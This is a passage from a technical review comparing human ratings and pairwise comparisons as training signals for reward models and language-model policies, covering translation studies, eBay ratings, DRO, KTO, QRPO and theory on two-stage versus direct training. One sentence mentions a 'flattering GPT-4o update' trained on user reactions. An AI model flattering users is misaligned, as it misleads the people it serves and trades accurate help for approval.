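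Participants used between 4 and 12 levels, about 6 on average. They spread the clips very unevenly across levels, and some levels contained only one clip. Averaging raw ratings across participants would make little sense, because a 4 could be one person's top level and another's middle level.

People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores from the simulator's reward function. Some of this variation is probably noise, but people may also have used different criteria from the reward function. For example, they were instructed to prefer slow, controlled arm movements to fast, unstable ones, and could have given this more or less weight than the reward function does.

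Despite this variation, the ratings were good enough to train on. Kharyal and colleagues fitted a reward model that used only the order of each person's levels. Training took one clip from each level, ranked the clips by predicted reward, and penalised differences between the predicted and human rankings. An older method sets numerical boundaries between levels and pulls the predictions for each level towards its midpoint. Hopping robots trained with the order-based model scored 1,410 on average, against 724 with the older method. The order-based model also did better with the arm.

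Participants reported a low workload from rating the clips, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three didn't fill in the survey. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so this result can't show that rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which people found rating less demanding than comparing, whereas the translation students reported the opposite.

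### Do the formats agree about chatbot replies?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item, then checked whether the reply with the higher average rating, rounded to a whole number, was also the one that people chose.

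| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In the paper, ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner, and ratings gave more ties than comparisons did. When both formats gave a winner, the winner was the same reply 66% of the time.

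Much of the disagreement probably comes from noise that affects both formats. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among people making comparisons, they gave half a point if only one of two verdicts was a tie. By that measure, agreement between one person and the combined verdict of three others was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is 63%, and unrelated verdicts with the same totals would score 56%. Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as asking one more person. But the 63% is for two panels of three, which should agree more often than a panel and an individual, so the format may still account for part of the disagreement.

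Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two replies shown side by side, using the same 7-point scale as for single replies. The two sets of ratings gave different winners 58% of the time. The researchers attribute this to people noticing different qualities when they see two replies together, but noise would have the same effect.

Trained annotators gave much more coherent answers in a dataset from NVIDIA. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had each annotator rate two replies on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much. The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This partly reflects the design, since people who have just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 will rarely prefer the second. The annotators also saw both replies while rating, unlike a user who rates a single reply.

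In 45.5% of pairs where both replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one reply. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than ratings. That is plausible, because a five-level scale can't separate every pair of replies. However, annotators couldn't declare a tie between valid replies, and the guidelines told them to prefer the shorter one if everything else was equal, so some of the consistent preferences may come from that rule.

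Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the comparisons with weighted Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement was only moderate for the raw comparisons, at 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those varied widely, and dropped another 22% with no clear winner. They compare this favourably with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. But selecting similar judgements automatically raises agreement, and removing close pairs removes the hardest comparisons, so the higher figure is not evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

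### Which labels train the better reward model

The cleaned NVIDIA data include both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and replies, so the two can be compared directly as training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two replies higher.

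| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons did equally well, as the 0.3-point gap between them is within sampling error. The weighted version multiplies each pair's training penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether annotators called the winner slightly better, better or much better. Leaving out these weights lowered the score more than switching between ratings and weighted comparisons did. The model trained on both ratings and comparisons scored slightly higher, but it also learned from more human judgements.

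In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons and found that Bradley-Terry models trained on them were weaker than those trained on comparisons collected directly. An operator who already has ratings may therefore do better to fit a model to the ratings themselves.

In the translation study, reward models trained on ratings were clearly better than those trained on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues tested the models on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predicted rewards with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. The rank correlation, which is negative because more edits mean a worse translation, had a magnitude of 0.22 for the model fitted to ratings and 0.13 for the one fitted to comparisons. Filtering out inconsistent raters raised the first figure to 0.23 and left the second at 0.13.

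This gap doesn't show that people rated more reliably than they compared, because a gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the human labels with automatic scores, which contain no human noise. The correlations were then 0.26 for ratings and again 0.13 for comparisons. One possible reason is that 800 ratings provide more numbers to learn from than 400 pairs. The simulated comparisons were also weak labels, because a large score difference of 0.3 became a preference of only 57%. In addition, about 80% of each model's training examples were other translations with automatic scores, so human judgements were a small part of the training data.

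Which reward model does better can also depend on whether people evaluate its replies by comparing or rating them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons from GPT-3.5 and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B. People judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated replies, the model trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and the model trained on ratings by 5.0. RewardBench also consists of pairs, which might favour reward models trained on comparisons, so the strong result for ratings there is more impressive.

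### Newer measurements

The best recent test of ratings and comparisons uses paintings rather than text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each type of painting in both formats, so differences between people or paintings can't explain any gap between the formats.

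Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's $W$ (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Part of this advantage may come from the coarse rating scale. An expert who sorts 50 paintings into five levels must leave many of them tied, while hundreds of comparisons can produce a full ranking.

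Ratings were still needed to fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to turn comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. When they tied both methods to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the resulting scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without those reference points.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies that used stored information about them, then repeated the task three days later. They chose the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. That difference could be chance in such a small sample, but it fits the translation students' trouble with close pairs.

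Ratings can be stable when the question is concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the kind of similarity. Different people still disagreed considerably, with correlations of 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Raters can therefore each be consistent but apply different standards, especially when a question requires interpretation. Similarity is also easier to define than quality, so these figures probably overstate how reliable quality ratings are.

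The largest recent difference between ratings and comparisons comes from an AI judge. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that when a 14-billion-parameter language model judged creative writing, ranking pieces by its absolute scores was 4.5 times as noisy as asking it to compare them directly. The noise estimate for scores includes the effect of the model's tendency to give scores within a narrow range. This result is useful for choosing how to prompt an AI judge, but people may use a scale differently.

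### Biases that raters share

High agreement among raters doesn't rule out a bias they all share. Five of Shah and colleagues' tasks had known answers, which can expose such a bias. Comparisons had lower error rates than ratings in all five, but those rates combine bias with random mistakes, so they don't show whether comparisons reduce shared bias.

Comparisons cancel out differences in how strict annotators are, but there is no similarly strong evidence that they remove biases annotators share. In the NVIDIA data, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their helpfulness ratings were higher for the second reply in 39.3% of pairs and for the first in 33.9%. The second reply may have come from a better model more often, but if its position did influence annotators, it affected comparisons and ratings about equally. Comparisons can also have their own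 biases, such as the limited attention in Xing's model.

People may even value different things when they rate replies than when they compare them. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, people who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the replies marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Neither judgment is obviously right, so we would have to decide what makes a reply good before calling either format less biased.

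*Command A* (2025) describes evaluations of a Cohere language model in which annotators score each reply from 1 to 5 and then state a preference. Developers who run such evaluations could measure how noisy each format is for the same people by repeating some items after a few days and recording the time per answer. But this wouldn't show how reliable customers' ratings are. Customers have no guidelines, practice items or pay, and they choose which outputs to rate. Before the 2018 study, an attempt to train a translation system on about 148,000 star ratings from an online shop had failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

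## Training a policy on ratings with and without a reward model

Averaging the ratings and fitting a least-squares reward model lead to the same policy for a small table of replies, but not for a language model, because almost none of a language model's possible replies have ratings. Users rarely rate even the replies they see. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, pressed thumbs up or thumbs down in about 0.6% of turns.

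Any training method also changes the probabilities of replies that nobody has rated, because all replies share the same network weights and their probabilities must add up to 1. A reward model gives each unrated reply an estimated reward, whereas a direct method adjusts only the probabilities of rated replies directly and changes the rest as a side effect.

### Raising the probability of logged replies

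The simplest direct method multiplies each logged reply's probability by its rating and maximises the average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\,\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

This goes wrong when all ratings are positive, as they are on a 1-to-5 scale. If each prompt has one logged reply, the sum is largest when every logged reply has a probability of 1, even those with one star. Subtracting 3 from every rating would change the outcome, although the ratings would contain the same information.

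The log also contains more of the replies that the old system gave often. Importance weights correct for this by dividing by $\mu(a\mid s)$, the probability with which the old system gave the reply. If ratings average to the true reward, the weighted ratings have the expected value

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a),$$

which is the new policy's value, provided that the old system could have given every reply that the new policy gives.

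Importance weights aren't enough when the log is finite. With one reply per prompt and positive ratings, the weighted sum is still largest when every logged reply has a probability of 1, however low its rating. Commercial translation systems usually give the same translation of a sentence every time, so that translation has a logged probability of 1 and every other has 0. The weights can't make up for the missing alternatives.

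Kreutzer and colleagues instead divide each translation's probability by the total for its training batch, which gives $\bar\pi_i$. Differentiating the batch's weighted average rating, $J=\sum_i\tilde r_i\bar\pi_i$, shows why this helps:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\ln\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}=\bar\pi_i\,(\tilde r_i-J).$$

Training now raises the probability of translations rated above $J$ and lowers the probability of those rated below it. $J$ acts as a baseline that training subtracts from every reward, so adding a constant to all the ratings has no effect.

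In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used the same objective but adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, short translations dominate a batch. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token translation is about 1,000 times as likely as a 20-token one and gets 99.9% of their combined weight when both are in the same batch.

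A single baseline for the whole batch still ignores how difficult each sentence is to translate. The best possible translation of a garbled sentence may get 3 stars, while a clumsy translation of an easy sentence gets 4. If the baseline is 3.5, training makes the first translation less likely and the second more likely.

When the log is small, a network with millions of weights can also raise the probability of the few hundred logged sentences by memorizing them almost word for word, without getting better at translating anything else.

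### A side-by-side test on 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues tested how much this matters in their 2018 study of student raters. They started with a German-to-English system trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs and tried to improve its translations of TED talks. They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The starting system scored 27.0.

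In one version, the system trained directly on the 800 rated translations. In the others, it produced five new translations of each sentence during training, and a reward model scored them. Kreutzer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated judgements computed from reference translations.

| Training signal | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
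| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| A computed score for every new translation | – | 32.5 |

All of these improvements over 27.0 are statistically significant. Replacing the students' ratings with noise-free ones didn't improve direct training and added only 0.1 points when training used a reward model, so noise was not the main obstacle. The same system gained 5.5 points when every new translation received a computed score, so the main obstacle was having too few scored translations.

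The reward model's lead of 0.6 points over using the ratings directly overstates the benefit of fitting a model to ratings, because the reward models also learned from 90,000 automatic scores that direct training did not use. The systems were also small recurrent networks that had not been trained on TED talks, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current language models.

### Star ratings from eBay

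More ratings don't help if they contain no information about quality. Kreutzer and colleagues had 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, of 69,412 product titles that eBay's production system had translated from English into Spanish. They used these ratings to train a different system, which had not been trained on product titles and initially scored 28.38 BLEU.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
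| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Logged titles with their ratings, used directly | 28.19 |
| Logged titles with shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| All logged titles, ratings ignored | 34.47 |
| Titles with five stars only | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Using the ratings directly did no better than using shuffled ratings. Copying the logged translations gained about six points and beat learning from rewards, because the production system was much better at product titles than the starting system. Without the random selection as a control, the operator might have credited the five-star filter with the whole gain.

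A hybrid method, which combined the logged ratings with a reward model's predictions for other translations, also failed. It raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points, from 53.93, but BLEU barely changed, at 28.41, and an error measure got worse. The reward model rated translations with serious mistakes far too highly. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with ratings it hadn't seen, while the same kind of model reached 0.88 when trained on computed scores.

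Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles, and the correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05. The experts barely agreed with each other either, so the task was hard. Users may also have been rating the product, its photograph or their purchase.

In simulations with product titles, direct methods did improve a neural system when they used computed scores. Cleaner ratings would therefore probably have helped at eBay, but they made no difference to direct training in the TED experiment.

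Users' searches were more useful for training than their star ratings. Training used 164,065 translated titles that users had clicked after a search, and rewarded each word that matched the query, so nobody had to judge a translation. The share of title words that matched a query rose to 68.1%, from 63.2% for a system that only learned to copy the titles, and BLEU reached 34.52.

### A squared loss for ratings

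Language models usually train with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and this penalty leads to a more principled way of using ratings directly. The best policy under the penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. Dividing by the total over all replies and taking logarithms gives

$$r(s,a)-v(s)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)},\qquad v(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

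Richemond and colleagues turn this equation into a training method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). It adjusts a policy and a second network $v$, the value function, to minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\tilde r_i-v(s_i)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)^2.$$

The exact solution for the three replies about the sky has a value function of 3.54, with $\beta=1$ and the old system's behavior as the reference policy.

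| Reply | Reference probability | Average rating | Rating minus $v$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 4.0 | 0.46 | 70% |
| B | 33% | 3.3 | −0.21 | 27% |
| C | 22% | 1.5 | −2.04 | 3% |

The squared loss averages out random errors. Suppose a rating is $\bar r+\varepsilon$, where $\bar r$ is the reply's long-run average and $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The expected square is then

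$$\left(\bar r-v-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\rm ref}}\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon),$$

and the second term doesn't depend on the policy. With enough ratings of each reply, the learner finds the same policy as it would without noise. If most replies have one rating, a flexible network may still fit the errors.

Bias doesn't average out in this way. If raters score every reply to a prompt half a point too high, the error shifts $v$ and leaves the policy unchanged. But if average ratings are the square of the true reward, DRO trains toward the distorted policy calculated earlier, which moves too little on some prompts and too far on others.

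### Why each prompt needs its own value

Suppose an easy prompt has two replies rated 5 and 4, and a hard prompt has two rated 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and $\beta=1$. The right values are 4.62 for the easy prompt and 1.62 for the hard one. The trained policy then gives the better reply 73% of the time on both prompts. If we used 3 for both prompts, the loss would push the probabilities of both replies up on the easy prompt and down on the hard one.

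In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy produces its own training data, subtracting the wrong number for a prompt only adds noise. The reason is that

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0,$$

so any constant drops out on average. Logged replies come from $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\theta$, and the corresponding sum usually isn't zero. Richemond and colleagues point out that an error in $v$ then biases the policy. They also bound the damage, which is smaller when the trained policy is close to the one that produced the log.

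Training on comparisons doesn't require a value function, because $v(s)$ cancels when the equations for two replies to the same prompt are subtracted. The difference in reward is then a difference of two log ratios. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

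Most prompts in user logs appear only once, which is a problem for DRO. If every prompt has one rated reply, setting $v(s_i)=\tilde r_i$ and leaving the policy unchanged makes the loss zero. DRO can learn from such a log only if $v$ generalises across prompts, for example by predicting that short factual questions usually get about 4 stars, so that a reply with 5 stars is better than expected. DRO uses the recorded ratings directly, but it also depends on a fitted model of how prompts affect ratings.

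### Replies missing from the log

Richemond and colleagues prove that DRO has a single best solution if the log and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that the same replies are possible under both. This condition is much more demanding than single-policy coverage.

To see what can go wrong, remove reply C from the log about the sky. The loss is zero whenever

$$\pi(A)+\pi(B)=\frac49e^{4.0-v}+\frac13e^{3.33-v}\le1,$$

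and C gets the remaining probability. With $v=3.51$, C gets almost nothing. With $v=4$, it gets 38%, up from 22% under the reference policy. Both solutions fit the log perfectly, so the ratings can't determine which one training finds. The loss contains no pessimism about unrated replies.

A language model gives every possible reply at least a tiny probability, so the support condition may hold formally when the old system sampled its replies at random, but a real log contains only a minute fraction of the possible replies. If the old system always gave the same reply to a prompt, the condition fails.

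### Thumbs up, thumbs down and KTO

*KTO* avoids the separate value function by using only the direction of a rating. Let $\ell=\ln\bigl(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\bigr)$, and let $z$ be an estimate, shared by the whole batch, of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the losses for a thumbs up and a thumbs down are

$$\lambda_{\rm up}\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(\ell-z))\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\rm down}\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\ell))\bigr].$$

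The two weights $\lambda$ can correct for unequal numbers of the two labels. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to make reasoning models more factual, cites this separate treatment of the labels as an advantage. Reweighting would be useful for assistant logs such as those in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), where 73% to 76% of the thumbs ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. Tripling the weight of each thumbs down would roughly balance the two labels' total weights.

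The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so a thumbs up has little effect if the policy gives the reply a very low probability. At $\beta(\ell-z)=-4$, the rating's effect is about one fourteenth of what it is at zero. This limits the damage from accidental presses, but it also reduces the effect of a correct rating of an unusually good reply.

*KTO* concludes that its method does as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons, though it also says that no single loss is best in every setting. Richemond and colleagues object that $z$ treats all prompts in a batch as if they had the same value function. They compared their own method with KTO on T5 language models of two sizes, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

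| Model size | DRO beats starting model | KTO beats starting model | DRO beats KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

Some of DRO's advantage in the test may come from having more detailed data. DRO trained on numerical scores, while KTO trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels that the researchers made by checking whether each score was above the batch average. They tried three penalty strengths for KTO and only a default setting for DRO in the main test, but KTO did best with the strongest penalty, so an even stronger one might have done better.

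Both methods trained on *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than people, scored the replies. For its detailed scores, GPT-4 saw all four replies to a prompt at once, which helped it apply the same standard to each. A user who sees only one reply can't compare replies this way. The experiment shows that DRO can learn from scores, but it doesn't test whether DRO can handle the noise, strictness or missing replies of a user log.

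In a smaller test, Richemond and colleagues replaced DRO's separate values with a single value for each batch, and the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. Using one network for both the policy and the value function reduced it to 55.5%. The value function therefore seems worth having, but it requires its own network.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Calculating $v(s)$ by sampling replies isn't practical, because a few very high rewards dominate the sum. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) estimates that it would take about $10^{40}$ replies per prompt if $\beta=0.1$ and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

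Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by changing the reward. It replaces a reply's score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's replies to the same prompt that score no higher. For the reference policy's own replies, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if ties are rare. The value function is therefore the same for every prompt and has an exact formula:

$$v=\beta\ln\int_0^1e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\ln\bigl[\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\bigr].$$

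For $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.77, so training raises the probability of a logged reply only if it scores higher than about 77% of the reference policy's replies. The policy trains on the same squared loss as DRO, but with $q$ in place of the rating and without a second network.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. DPO and SimPO trained on which of two replies scored higher, REBEL on the difference between the scores, and QRPO on score quantiles. The first four rows below show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot replies. The last row shows the average share of tests that programs passed on LeetCode coding problems.

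| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO did best with Llama, but with Mistral it performed about the same as the best comparison method. The LeetCode result is the most relevant to ratings, because a program's pass rate is a meaningful number that is lost in a comparison.

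For chat, an existing reward model supplied all the scores, including those for the extra replies used to calculate quantiles. QRPO therefore removes the value function but not the reward model. Matrenok and colleagues did not compare QRPO with DRO or KTO. They explain that DRO needs joint training and has no open implementation, and that KTO pursues a different objective and did worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests.

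An operator could use human ratings instead, but people would have to rate several replies to each prompt. A bias that preserves the order of the average ratings, such as the $r^2$ curve, wouldn't change the quantiles calculated from them. The policy would still learn from ranks, so it would treat a large improvement the same as a small one that passes the same number of replies.

However, when the learner converts single noisy ratings to quantiles, their errors no longer average out. Suppose quality and rating noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A reply that is better than 97.7% of the alternatives then has an average quantile of only 87.6%, however many single ratings the learner converts. The operator therefore has to average each reply's ratings before the learner converts them to quantiles.

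### What fresh replies add

A policy trained on a fixed log also learns only from replies that an earlier system produced. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this hurt the performance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In every version, the same reward model scored the replies to user prompts. Offline DPO used replies generated before training, while the other versions kept generating new ones.

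| Training method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, new replies from a model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, new replies from the current model | 83.1% |
| GRPO, another method that uses new replies | 75.2% |

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the gap was smaller. Offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, and DPO with new answers from the current model reached 58.7%. A program checked these answers, so the benefit of new answers doesn't depend on a learned reward model.

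This experiment shows why developers want a way to score new replies. It doesn't compare recorded ratings with a fitted model, because even the offline version got its labels from a model. An operator could also have people score new replies, by releasing an updated system and collecting another round of ratings, but that would no longer be offline learning.

Most attempts to learn from deployed assistants also use a model to turn user feedback into a training signal for the policy. Han and colleagues and *CharacterFlywheel* fitted reward models to users' reactions, and OpenAI presumably did something similar for its flattering GPT-4o update. Other researchers infer a score from what the user writes next. In the Cider Chat data, about 67% of conversations had a follow-up message that could be used this way, while 2% had a thumbs rating.

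*Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows a more careful way to assign such scores. A language model first decides whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it is, the model scores the assistant's attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0; otherwise it gives no score. The score is a prediction of what the user meant, so its errors can be systematic, like a reward model's.

Results also depend on whether the feedback comes from real or simulated users. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained models on a log of written feedback from each. Training on feedback from real conversations improved instruction following and chat quality but left scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. The simulated users' feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of cases, and training on it transferred well to test tasks from the same source. A method that works with simulated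 feedback may therefore work much less well with feedback from real users.

### When skipping the reward model costs accuracy

Two-stage training fits a reward model and then finds the best policy for it, while DPO does both in one stage. Theory on the two approaches explains when a separate reward model helps, but it mostly covers comparisons rather than ratings.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards and policies that depend linearly on known features, with $d_R$ parameters for the reward and $d_P$ for the policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and measures of coverage, their bounds on suboptimality are

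$$\beta K+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\quad\text{for two stages}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\quad\text{for DPO}.$$

$K$ measures how far the best policy is from the reference policy. Two-stage training can use a very small $\beta$, which makes the first term negligible. DPO can't, because its second term would grow. The best $\beta$ for DPO is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes both terms shrink like $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

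Which method does better then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. If the reward has 100 parameters and the policy has 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons as training with a reward model to get the same bound. If both have the same number of parameters, neither method has a clear advantage once DPO uses its best $\beta$.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes unlimited data and examines what happens when a model can't represent the right answer.

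| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | Two stages are at least as good | Either can be better |

Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) tested these predictions, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. When the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, two-stage training did better than a version of DPO that used new replies. DPO did better when the reward model was restricted instead. The experiments are small, but they isolate the causes well.

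Shi and colleagues also argue that language makes the policy harder to learn than the reward. Suppose a reply earns a point for mentioning the scattering of sunlight. A reward model scores the finished reply, so it only has to detect the mention. The policy has to choose the first word, and the right probability for that word depends on how likely the continuations are to mention scattering.

In their two-token example, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model fitted by searching for the right features has an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is about $d/n$. With $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, the reward model's error is roughly 110 times smaller. However, the proof that DPO can't do better requires about $d^2$ comparisons, or 100 million here. With that many comparisons, their guarantee for a computationally efficient reward-learning method is worse than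 $d/n$. The advantage is therefore proven only for the search, which would be impractical with so many features.

### What carries over to ratings

The argument about restricted policies doesn't depend on comparisons. Suppose the company that must choose one style for all its prompts now has exactly correct ratings, half of its prompts are simple, and the reference policy uses each style half the time. Detailed answers are worth 0.3 less than brief ones on simple prompts and 0.7 more on hard ones, so they are better by 0.2 on average. The old system used both styles equally on simple prompts but gave detailed answers to only 5% of hard ones.

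With the best $v$ for each type of prompt, DRO minimises

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\,p_s(1-p_s)\,(\Delta_s-\beta L)^2.$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of detailed answers in the log, $\Delta_s$ is their advantage in reward, and $L$ is the log-odds that the new policy gives a detailed answer. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ is 0.25 for simple questions and 0.0475 for hard ones. The solution is therefore

$$\beta L=\frac{0.25(-0.3)+0.0475(0.7)}{0.25+0.0475}\approx-0.14.$$

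With $\beta=0.1$, DRO gives detailed answers only 20% of the time, even with unlimited ratings and no noise. A reward model fitted to the same log would learn all four rewards exactly. The policy trained on it would weigh the two types of question by how common they are and give detailed answers 88% of the time. Its true value would be 0.68, against 0.54 for DRO. Weighting the log so that both styles count equally would fix the problem in this example, but only if the operator knows how often the old system used each style.

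The number of parameters also affects how accurately a reward model can be learned from ratings. In a linear model with $d$ parameters and rating noise of variance $\sigma^2$, least squares has an average squared error of $\sigma^2d/n$ on the $n$ logged replies. With noise of one star and 10,000 ratings, a reward model is typically off by 0.1 stars if it has 100 parameters and by 0.5 stars if it has 2,500. This error doesn't include the exponential constants that appear in the theory of comparisons, but a simple reward is still easier to learn accurately.

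Unlike DPO, one-stage learning from ratings must learn the value of every prompt as well as the policy. Two-stage learning from ratings doesn't need this value when it optimises the policy, because adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

The argument for skipping the reward model also applies here. If a small reward model can recognise only length and tone, more ratings won't enable it to distinguish a correct explanation from a fluent but incorrect one, and a policy trained on it will have the same limit. A larger policy trained directly on the ratings could learn the difference if the log contains enough rated examples of both.

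## Ratings in tasks with many steps

So far, a task has ended after one action. A chatbot that helps a customer return a parcel has a longer task, because each of its messages affects what the customer writes next. In a many-step task, the system sees a context, takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new context that depends on that action. The number of steps, $H$, is called the horizon. The sequence of contexts and actions is a path, and its total reward is

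$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h).$$

The best policy has the highest average total reward, so it may choose an action with a low immediate reward to reach a better context later. With only one step ($H=1$), the problem is a contextual bandit.

Importance weights, which correct for how often the old system chose each action, become impractical in tasks with many steps. Jiang and Xie show this with a task that has one context and two actions, where the old system chose by coin flip. When evaluating a policy that always takes the first action, every path that contains the second gets a weight of zero. With 20 steps, only about one path in a million remains, and its rating is multiplied by about a million. A learner that estimates each step's reward separately can use half of the log for each action, but it needs a rating for every step or a way to infer each step's reward from a rating of the whole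 path.

### Order-preserving bias over several steps

Suppose people rate every step, and their average rating is the square of the true reward. The better action at any step still gets the higher rating. This is enough to find the best reply to a single prompt, but not to find the path with the highest total reward.

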